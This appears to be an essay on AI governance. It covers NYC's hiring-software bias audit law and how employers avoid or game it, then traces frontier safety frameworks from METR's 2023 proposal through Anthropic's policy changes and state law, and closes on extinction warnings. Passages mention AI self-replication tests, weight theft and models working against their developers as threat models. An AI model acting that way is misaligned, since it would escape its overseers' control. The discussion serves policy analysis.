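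Governments face a version of the hospital manager's problem when they buy AI, and some have tried to solve it with checklists. In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) studied two such checklists and spoke with officials who had seen them used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They also asked a Harvard laboratory to find ways for a vendor to satisfy one checklist while defeating its purpose. Most of these involved reading the requirements narrowly. For instance, a vendor could say that a model was too complex to explain when a simple model would have been as accurate, and an official without technical knowledge would have no reason to object.

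Zick and colleagues describe a system that passes a test a layperson would accept. It predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, and it is equally accurate for Black and white people, but its mistakes rate Black people too dangerous and white people too safe. They conclude that a checklist can remind an expert but can't replace one. They then ask who verifies that the expert knows enough, and expect that some governing body will have to certify AI experts.

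Judging by IAPP's own research, the AIGP is a weak candidate for that job. In September 2026 Casovan, who runs IAPP's AI governance center, published *AI Governance Skills Framework*, which sorts the field into eight types of work: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. A single exam with no prerequisites can show that a person knows the vocabulary of all eight, but not that they could find the fault in the crime-prediction system. Casovan hopes to match the job profiles to training later but thinks the market has to mature first.

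ISACA, an association best known for certifying auditors of information systems, was adding a competing AI governance credential in October 2026, according to *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026). More certificates give employers more choice, but employers can't evaluate them all. Accreditation is supposed to help. IAPP's *The International Association of Privacy Professionals* lists older privacy certificates as accredited under ISO 17024, a standard for bodies that certify people, and says that two of the smallest lack the test data to apply. The AIGP apparently had no such accreditation either, according to *Is the IAPP AIGP Certification Worth It in 2026?* by Training Camp, a company that sells exam preparation.

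California has begun to answer the question by law. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two acts that set up a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The registry doesn't have to be fully running until January 1, 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*). The governor says its standards cover auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Those standards are worth having, but an honest and independent auditor could still accept the crime-prediction system's equal accuracy as proof that it was fair.

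## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City was requiring some employers to hire AI auditors three years before California set up a registry of them. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The audit tests whether the software's results differ between groups such as sexes or races. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the software. The law created demand for a kind of expert that few companies had hired before. It sets no minimum result, so an employer may keep using a tool however badly it does in the audit.

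### What the auditor calculates

The audit mostly requires simple arithmetic. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the software advanced, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. If the software selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. U.S. federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

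Some hiring software scores applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants, and compares those shares as ratios. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires separate ratios for the sexes, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of the two. Its sample audits cover 2 sexes, 7 racial and ethnic groups, and 14 combinations, so a full audit contains 23 ratios.

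Auditors find it harder to get the data than to do the calculations. Most employers rent the software from a vendor, which often holds the records and has no duties under the law. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get data. Some auditors guessed applicants' race from their names, although the rules forbid it. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because women make up about half the country's population.

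### What a good ratio can hide

The ratio doesn't measure validity, which is whether the software picks people who can do the job. Software that chose applicants by lottery would get excellent ratios if enough people applied. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives the example of an interview app that scored answers in German as competent English. If the app did this equally for every group, an audit would not show the problem.

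Software can also select men and women at equal rates but make more errors with one group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of each are qualified, and the software advances 40 of each. The ratio of the selection rates is 1. But if all 40 of the men it advances are qualified and only 20 of the women are, it has rejected 10 qualified men and 30 qualified women.

For scoring software, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss differences among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But an employer that interviews only the top 20 might see 16 men and 4 women, a ratio of 0.25. The law also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, so software that marks down every applicant over 50 could still have ratios of 1.

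The department gives the example of software that scores applicants for "culture fit." A quarter of Asian women score above the median, compared with three quarters of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. Under Local Law 144, the employer could still use this software once it had posted the table of results, though other discrimination laws would apply.

When a group is small, one person can change its ratio a lot. In another of the department's examples, the software advances 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Advancing one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule therefore lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This is statistically sensible, but it removes the smallest minorities from the results.

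### How the rule came to cover fewer tools

City Council member Laurie Cumbo sponsored the bill in early 2020, and the Council passed it in late 2021. The original proposal covered most automated hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. The final law covers only those that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and the department had to define that phrase.

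New York City's law requires an audit only if the software's output is the sole factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules a conclusion reached in some other way. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties. An employer that ranks applicants by score alone needs an audit, but another can avoid one by saying that its recruiters give the score the same weight as the résumé.

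The department published drafts in September and December 2022 and took comments on each. The department said it changed the definition in the second draft "to ensure greater focus." Commenters on that draft included the personnel software company Workday, the Society for Human Resource Management, the law firm Gibson Dunn and the New York Civil Liberties Union, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. NYU Langone, a hospital system, asked the department to consider exempting health care. The hospital system had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year and said a ten-day wait would prolong its staff shortages.

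Groves and colleagues counted 46 comments in that round, including 13 from civil society organizations, seven from software developers, six from employment law firms, four from audit firms and three from employment platforms. Vendors and platforms generally thought the rule was too broad. Civil society groups often asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" test, predicting that employers would use it to claim they were exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and the department kept it. Audit firms, which would sell independent audits, supported them.

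Some of the interviewees who knew how the law was drafted also blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers. Industry pressure is therefore a likely cause, though some of the researchers had submitted comments on the civil society side. The phrase was also already in the 2021 law, so the department could define it narrowly or broadly but could not delete it. In the final rule of April 2023, the department went against industry on one point by dropping a condition from an earlier draft, which had covered only software whose developers had refined it with cross-validation or with separate training and testing data. Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules* says this change broadened the law.

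### How many employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell students looked for audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, they searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City. Most of the employers sampled had hired Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

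The 95 percent that posted no audit were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may have used no such software, others may have decided that theirs was exempt, and others may have hidden a bad result. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The lawyer Reid Skibell told Law360 that an employer can "unilaterally opt out."

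Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors in the Groves interviews said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate that rule, and several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories but took it down before the students began their search.

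An employer with a low ratio has good reason not to publish it. The city's fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination suit that costs much more. The city was also unlikely to notice a missing report.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement during the law's first two years. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department's own check had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential noncompliance that the department had missed. If the city's chance of catching a violation is roughly 1 in 17, the expected fine for a year is no more than about $32,000. This estimate is crude because the 17 were only potential violations.

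DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective." Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the review criticized how the department handled complaints, on which enforcement mostly relied, and that the department promised to adopt most of the recommendations. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, one of the busiest bias auditors, which would gain clients from stricter enforcement.

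### An auditor chosen by the audited

An employer buying a bias audit may not want an accurate one, whereas the usual buyer of a credence good wants quality but can't recognize it. The applicants and the city need an accurate audit, but they neither choose nor pay the auditor. The auditor's income comes from the companies it is supposed to judge, as with the website seals that Edelman studied.

A commenter who signed only as Chris warned the department in January 2023 that auditors are an industry with interests of their own and might favor large clients if nobody regulated them. The final rule bars an auditor from having a job with, or a financial stake in, the employer or the vendor, but it doesn't count the audit fee, or the prospect of next year's fee, as a stake.

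The law does not require auditors to hold a license, pass an exam or be accredited. The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed had backgrounds in social statistics, software engineering, personnel work and occupational psychology. The researchers also heard that some employers had their own staff do the audit, reasoning that another department counted as independent. Several interviewees also sold advice, and two of them said it paid better than audits. Both refused to call themselves auditors because they believed an auditor may not give advice.

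Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination. The team found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organizations. Eleven firms did the auditing, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI) produced 56 percent of the reports.

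In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This seems to contradict the nine in 386 that Wright's team found, but the two are closer than they look. If each of an audit's 23 ratios had a 2.3 percent chance of falling below 0.8, about 41 percent of audits would contain at least one. (The ratios aren't really independent, which would probably lower that share somewhat.)

The quality of the data is more worrying. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question. If the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones, the figure would be 28 percent.

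About 16 percent of reports used test data, which the rule allows when an employer has too few real applicants. One such audit used scores from a random number generator, so its results gave no information about the software. Another auditor declared whether each tool had "passed," and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

An honest auditor can also produce a flattering result if the client chooses the data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the law allows an audit to leave out time periods as long as the summary discloses it. Suppose software advances, on average, 40 percent of one group and 30 percent of another, a ratio of 0.75, and 200 people from each group apply every quarter. By chance, the ratio in any one quarter will be above 0.8 about 32 percent of the time. An employer that can pick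 the best of four quarters will have a ratio above 0.8 about 79 percent of the time. An auditor told Groves's team that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that "would give stellar results."

### Borrowing from financial auditing

Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, so that arrangement alone doesn't make an audit worthless. But financial audits are subject to constraints that bias audits aren't. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals, forbids auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. A public oversight board inspects auditors' work and can discipline them. Listed companies also can't exempt themselves from being audited.

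Several researchers want to bring parts of this system to AI. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) recommended that auditors disclose key findings for peer review and that someone formally evaluate, and perhaps accredit, the auditors. Groves and colleagues suggested an equivalent of the oversight board. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam and colleagues, 2024) set out criteria, modeled on financial audits, for audits under the New York law.

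Accreditation would keep out people who can't do the work, but it would do less to stop able auditors from favoring clients who might hire them again. Random assignment addresses that problem directly. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Audits of hiring software are harder to recheck than pollution readings, because the second auditor needs the same applicant data, which the vendor may not want to hand over again.

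Publishing methods and results would be cheaper. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file every audit with the enforcing agency in a standard format, and the agency to post them all on one public page. They also want auditors to report how the software treated applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and to measure differences between groups at the employer's actual cutoff score. These changes would make it easier to spot an auditor whose clients always get good results.

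None of these remedies affects an employer that never hires an auditor. To reach those employers, Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. This is probably the most important change, and it is close to what civil society groups asked for in 2023.

### The case for a narrow duty

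The impact ratio captures only one idea of fairness, but a compliance officer can understand it, budget for it and check whether someone has calculated it. A broader duty to make hiring software fair might have led to years of argument about definitions. One auditor called the law the "first pancake," which comes out badly but has to be made before the others. Another said it had got clients thinking about responsible AI. Having to calculate a ratio also taught something to clients who, according to one auditor, believed they could not be biased because they collected no data on race or sex.

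The law may also have changed what some employers do. One company told Wright's team that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City. Whether that helped applicants depends on what replaced it. In a comment to the department, a man named Tim said the usual alternative is a recruiter who glances at a résumé for ten seconds and keeps no record of why he rejected it. Employers don't have to publish impact ratios for their recruiters, so nobody can say whether software with a ratio of 0.75 is worse than the people it replaced.

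It is less clear how far the idea spread. Thirty-one organizations in 16 months is very few for a city with many thousands of employers, and some of the 31 were vendors that had no duty to publish. The stories about changed attitudes come from people who sell audits and related advice. Some of the idea's limits were also forgotten as it spread. One vendor wrote that its bias audit had made sure "any biases" did not influence its screening features, a much broader claim than ratios for race and sex can support.

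### Hiring laws since Local Law 144

Other governments have been readier to act on biased hiring software than to adopt the yearly audit. Since January 2026, Illinois's amended Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has forbidden discriminatory uses (Cunningham and Witt 2026). This avoids the oddest feature of New York's law, since an Illinois employer can't make a discriminatory tool acceptable by publishing its results. But the Illinois law creates no steady demand for auditors, and rejected applicants may have trouble proving discrimination without an audit's figures. Colorado's 2023 rule on algorithms in insurance also didn't require independent auditors.

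The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of very large online platforms, not employers. When Groves's team did its interviews, the big management consulting firms were selling those audits but not New York's. California regulators were tightening their scrutiny of hiring software by July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). The state's new auditor registry provides part of the oversight that New York's law lacked.

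New York City's enforcement may be about to change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from a law firm that defends companies in such cases, says the department has more money and staff and a new research division under Sam Levine. Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, became commissioner early in the year. The alert advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, pricing models and customer service chatbots. A company that does so will have to write down which tools it considers exempt, and the commissioner can subpoena records.

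## Frontier safety frameworks, from proposal to law

The companies that build the most capable AI models wrote their own safety rules, and governments later turned parts of them into law. These frontier safety frameworks are published plans in which a developer names dangerous capabilities in advance, tests its models for them and ties safeguards to the results. The idea went from a nonprofit's proposal to law in California and New York in a little over two years. Both states require developers to publish a plan, but neither requires the promise that gave the plan its force, which was to stop building more capable models whenever the safeguards weren't ready.

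### The proposal and the first policy

In September 2023 the nonprofit evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies," where scaling means making models more capable. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five parts of a good policy. The developer decides which test results would show that further scaling is unsafe, what protections it needs, and how it will test its models. It also commits to a response if a model passes a limit before the protections are ready, and gives outsiders a way to check that it follows the policy.

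METR's main example was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Its developer would have to prevent users from getting such help and prevent anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which are enough to run a copy). A developer that couldn't stop the misuse would have to withhold the model even from its own staff, and one that couldn't protect the weights would have to avoid building more models with that ability until its security improved. METR thought that models able to automate AI research might call for an indefinite pause.

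Anthropic had adopted such a policy a week earlier, on September 19. Anthropic (2023) credited the framework to ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano. The company defined AI Safety Levels, modeled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for a level.

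Both documents dealt with competitors. METR would let a developer keep scaling if rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them, such as pressing for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic allowed for loosening its rules in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival, but was otherwise stricter. It wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own.

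Some people who wanted AI development to stop disliked the proposal from the start. They suspected that the phrase "responsible scaling" would reassure officials that scaling could go on while companies worked out the details. METR had written that voluntary commitments would be insufficient, and in October it edited its page after readers worried that it seemed to offer them as a substitute for regulation or for an immediate global pause. Defenders replied that a policy based on tests could specify what should trigger a pause and what should end it, which a general call to pause did not. LessWrong, a forum where much of this argument took place, lists an October post titled "RSPs are pauses done right" in its index *Responsible Scaling Policies*.

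### From company policy to law

Officials began using the phrase almost immediately. By late September 2023, according to METR, it had appeared in a California state senator's press release and a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. The following month the British government, which was about to host the first international AI safety summit, recommended "responsible capability scaling" to developers. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the recommendation and repeated its promise to pause.

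OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. Signing is voluntary but gives developers a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. California's SB 53 became law that September. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. The table shows how these texts treat the promise to pause.

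| Text | What the developer does if its safeguards fall behind |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Pauses scaling or delays release |
| METR's proposal, September 2023 | Pauses, or continues and admits openly that its scaling is unsafe |
| OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | Doesn't release a model with more than "medium" remaining risk, or develop one further with more than "high" |
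| Google DeepMind's framework, May 2024 | Puts release or development on hold, or adds other measures such as more precise tests |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | In the extreme, doesn't develop or release the model at all |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 2025 | Follows whatever it wrote in its own framework |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Delays only if it is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |

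Legislators in both states had sought stricter laws. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, left that ban out of SB 53. The New York legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, but the negotiated amendments removed it.

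In other respects the laws are tougher than the company policies. Anthropic's 2023 definition of a catastrophe began at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while SB 53's begins at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law also protects employees who report dangers and requires developers to report serious incidents to the state. A developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

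Each developer still sets its own thresholds. *Responsible Scaling*, from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had suggested tying the safety levels to yearly probabilities of harm. If a company set the threshold for Level 4 at 1 in 10,000 a year before safeguards, Level 3 would begin at 1 in a million. Neither state's law sets a number like this. Enforcing a company's own plan also gives the company a reason to promise less.

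### How Anthropic dropped its promise

Anthropic loosened its policy gradually. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself would prompt more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. It also disclosed some small breaches of the old policy, including a round of tests finished three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May it stopped requiring Level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, and it put Level 3 safeguards into use for the first time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the central promise, a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections.

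The version of February 24, 2026 replaced that promise with two lists. One covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the other covers what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests had given ambiguous results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. A slower laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were out by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no company could meet the highest requirements alone, since the research organization RAND had judged that defending model weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible." Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened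 competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the world could become less safe because the careless ones would set the pace. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer's models carry a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe and those of two rivals carry 3 percent each, or about 7 percent in total. If the careful developer pauses, the total falls to about 6 percent. The pause increases the total risk only if the rivals' gains in customers, staff and influence raise their risk by more than half a percentage point each. Nobody has measured that effect. The argument could be right, but it also serves Anthropic's interests.

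The remaining promise depends heavily on competitors. Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. A single careless competitor close behind would release it from both commitments. The main test for "highly capable" is also demanding. Anthropic's models must be able to replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or automation must plausibly have doubled the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 the company clarified that the doubling condition isn't met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other bottlenecks keep overall progress steady.

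OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw a broken promise, and that some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Others complained that Anthropic's staff had told them to treat the policy as binding. Under METR's 2023 clause, a developer that kept scaling because of its rivals would have had to declare its own scaling unsafe. Anthropic made no such declaration, and wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

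Anthropic defends the change by saying that it replaced a promise it expected to break with duties it could meet. Every three to six months, it now publishes a report on the risks of its models and any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. Outside experts must review the reports once its models become highly capable. The new policy gives officials more information than the old one did, but less certainty about what Anthropic would do if a report found serious problems.

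Anthropic still delayed its models after dropping the promise. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It apparently never announced a delay this long while the promise was in force. But because the delay is voluntary, Anthropic can also choose to end it.

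### Why the idea spread

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic makes a slightly weaker claim, that the frameworks helped to inform those rules. Anthropic has an interest in this history, and its account is a little generous. It writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks "within a few months," though Google DeepMind took eight months.

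A small group of people spread the idea as they changed jobs. Christiano had led safety research at OpenAI before founding the organization that housed ARC Evals, and in April 2024 the US government made him head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. Holden Karnofsky, whom METR thanked for help with the framing, later joined Anthropic and worked on its policy. Jade Leung went from OpenAI to the British government's institute. METR had predicted something like this in 2023, writing that people with experience running company policies would be valuable hires for regulators. Such ties probably explain why the idea reached the British government within weeks, but they explain less about California and New York, where the legislators who wrote the bills had not worked for any of these organizations.

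Companies' preference for rules they already follow better explains which version became law than why any law passed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic, which already published a framework, endorsed SB 53. The law added some work for Anthropic but also required its competitors to publish frameworks. This looks like mild regulatory capture, but it could equally be sensible lawmaking, since a legislature that wants compliance has good reason to start from what companies have shown they can do. Many in the industry would have preferred no state laws, and lobbied Congress to override them.

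Governments also needed something to adopt, because after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 ministers were under pressure to act on a technology that few of their officials understood. METR's five-part outline was one of the few concrete proposals available. In 2023, *Coordinated Pausing* offered another, proposing that all developers pause if one of them found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It addressed the problem of rivals more directly, but no government made it law. Each company could adopt METR's idea without first reaching an agreement with the others.

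No AI catastrophe preceded the laws, whereas Australia and Newfoundland wrote their rules on consultants' use of AI after the Deloitte scandals. Legislators also couldn't have learned much from results, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a framework prevented. Imitation fits better as the mechanism of diffusion. Comparing the laws' wording with the company texts would test this better than either side's recollection.

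### How strong the idea was

METR's best argument was that people who disagreed about the danger could support the same policy. Scaling would continue unless tests found dangerous abilities, so both people who expected catastrophe and people who thought the fear exaggerated could accept it. The logic is sound, and it probably helped win over governments that didn't want to take a side. But the policy works only if the tests can detect dangerous abilities, and METR warned at the time that the science of such tests was very new.

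Companies had published little of that science. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-nine percent were about improving the human feedback used in training, which also makes chatbots more useful and so easier to sell. Another 24 percent were about explaining models' internal workings. Only nine papers, or 11 percent, concerned tests for dangerous capabilities, and none studied how to keep a model safe if it turned out to be working against its developer. The count leaves out unpublished research and anything not written up as a paper, so it probably understates the testing that companies did for their frameworks. Even so, these numbers make it less surprising that Anthropic complained in 2026 that the science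 of evaluation couldn't give it definite answers.

A larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while its attention to bias faded. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes uses and harms such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since companies have little reason to publicize problems with products they have already sold. That is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the universities' share was only 6 percent. Outside researchers also lack data on how people use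 the products.

Frontier safety frameworks and the laws built on them are meant for rare disasters that a developer might prevent before release, so they do little about everyday failures. SB 53, for example, gives almost no help to a hospital whose software misses sepsis cases, even if the developer of the underlying model complies perfectly. Leaving such cases to other laws is reasonable if those laws cover the hospital.

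### The next proposal, a limit on capability itself

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a new kind of threshold. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted developers to share a measure called perplexity and base common limits on it, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and developers would pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. This is the structure METR used in 2023, but general ability triggers the limits instead of a particular danger such as help with weapons.

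Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into a useful assistant. If the model gives the actual next word (strictly, the next word or piece of a word) a probability of *p*ᵢ at each of *n* positions, then

loss = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one fifth would have a perplexity of 5, as if it were guessing among five equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. METR, still acting as an outside evaluator, analyzed OpenAI's figures within days. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity (the loss) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If those are natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2 percent a year in the first period and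 about 14 percent a year in the second.

The measure has some advantages over the capability tests that frustrated Anthropic. It is a single number, and every developer already calculates something like it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls it a good candidate for one such measure and thanks OpenAI for publishing data that could help its competitors. The limits are vaguer. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary by a Canadian education researcher, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if developers later agree on numbers, but Altman and Brockman offered the proposal only as a starting point.

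Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss figures and praised OpenAI for going first, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Kaplan argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. He also argued that developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, since a company that reached the limit could keep improving its models that way without changing its loss.

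Anthropic also has its own proposal to promote. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and asks for legislation that would include risk assessments, outside evaluators inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. Kaplan's objections stand regardless of that interest, because they concern what the number measures.

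Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones that each developer could adopt on its own, promising not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023 and withdrew it in 2026. If a company stopped at a limit, its rivals would again carry on. Legislation could remove that problem within one country, but the states that turned the first frameworks into law left out the requirement to stop.

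## Public warnings that AI could cause human extinction

In September 2023, METR proposed that developers stop building more capable models if their safeguards fell behind. Thousands of people had already signed a letter asking developers to stop, and public figures have signed two more warnings since that letter. A minister who can't judge whether AI might kill everyone can still recognize the names under a warning, so the three texts are a good test of how well-known signatories affect the way policymakers receive a claim.

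| | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizer | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Request | Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Early headlines | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak | "Top AI executives" | Prince Harry, Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon, Steve Wozniak |
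| Did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign? | No | Yes | No |

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter to AI developers from a nonprofit that describes itself as the world's oldest and largest AI think tank. Its signers asked developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. Companies were to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. The letter doesn't mention extinction, but its list of worries begins with propaganda and lost jobs and ends with "loss of control of our civilization."

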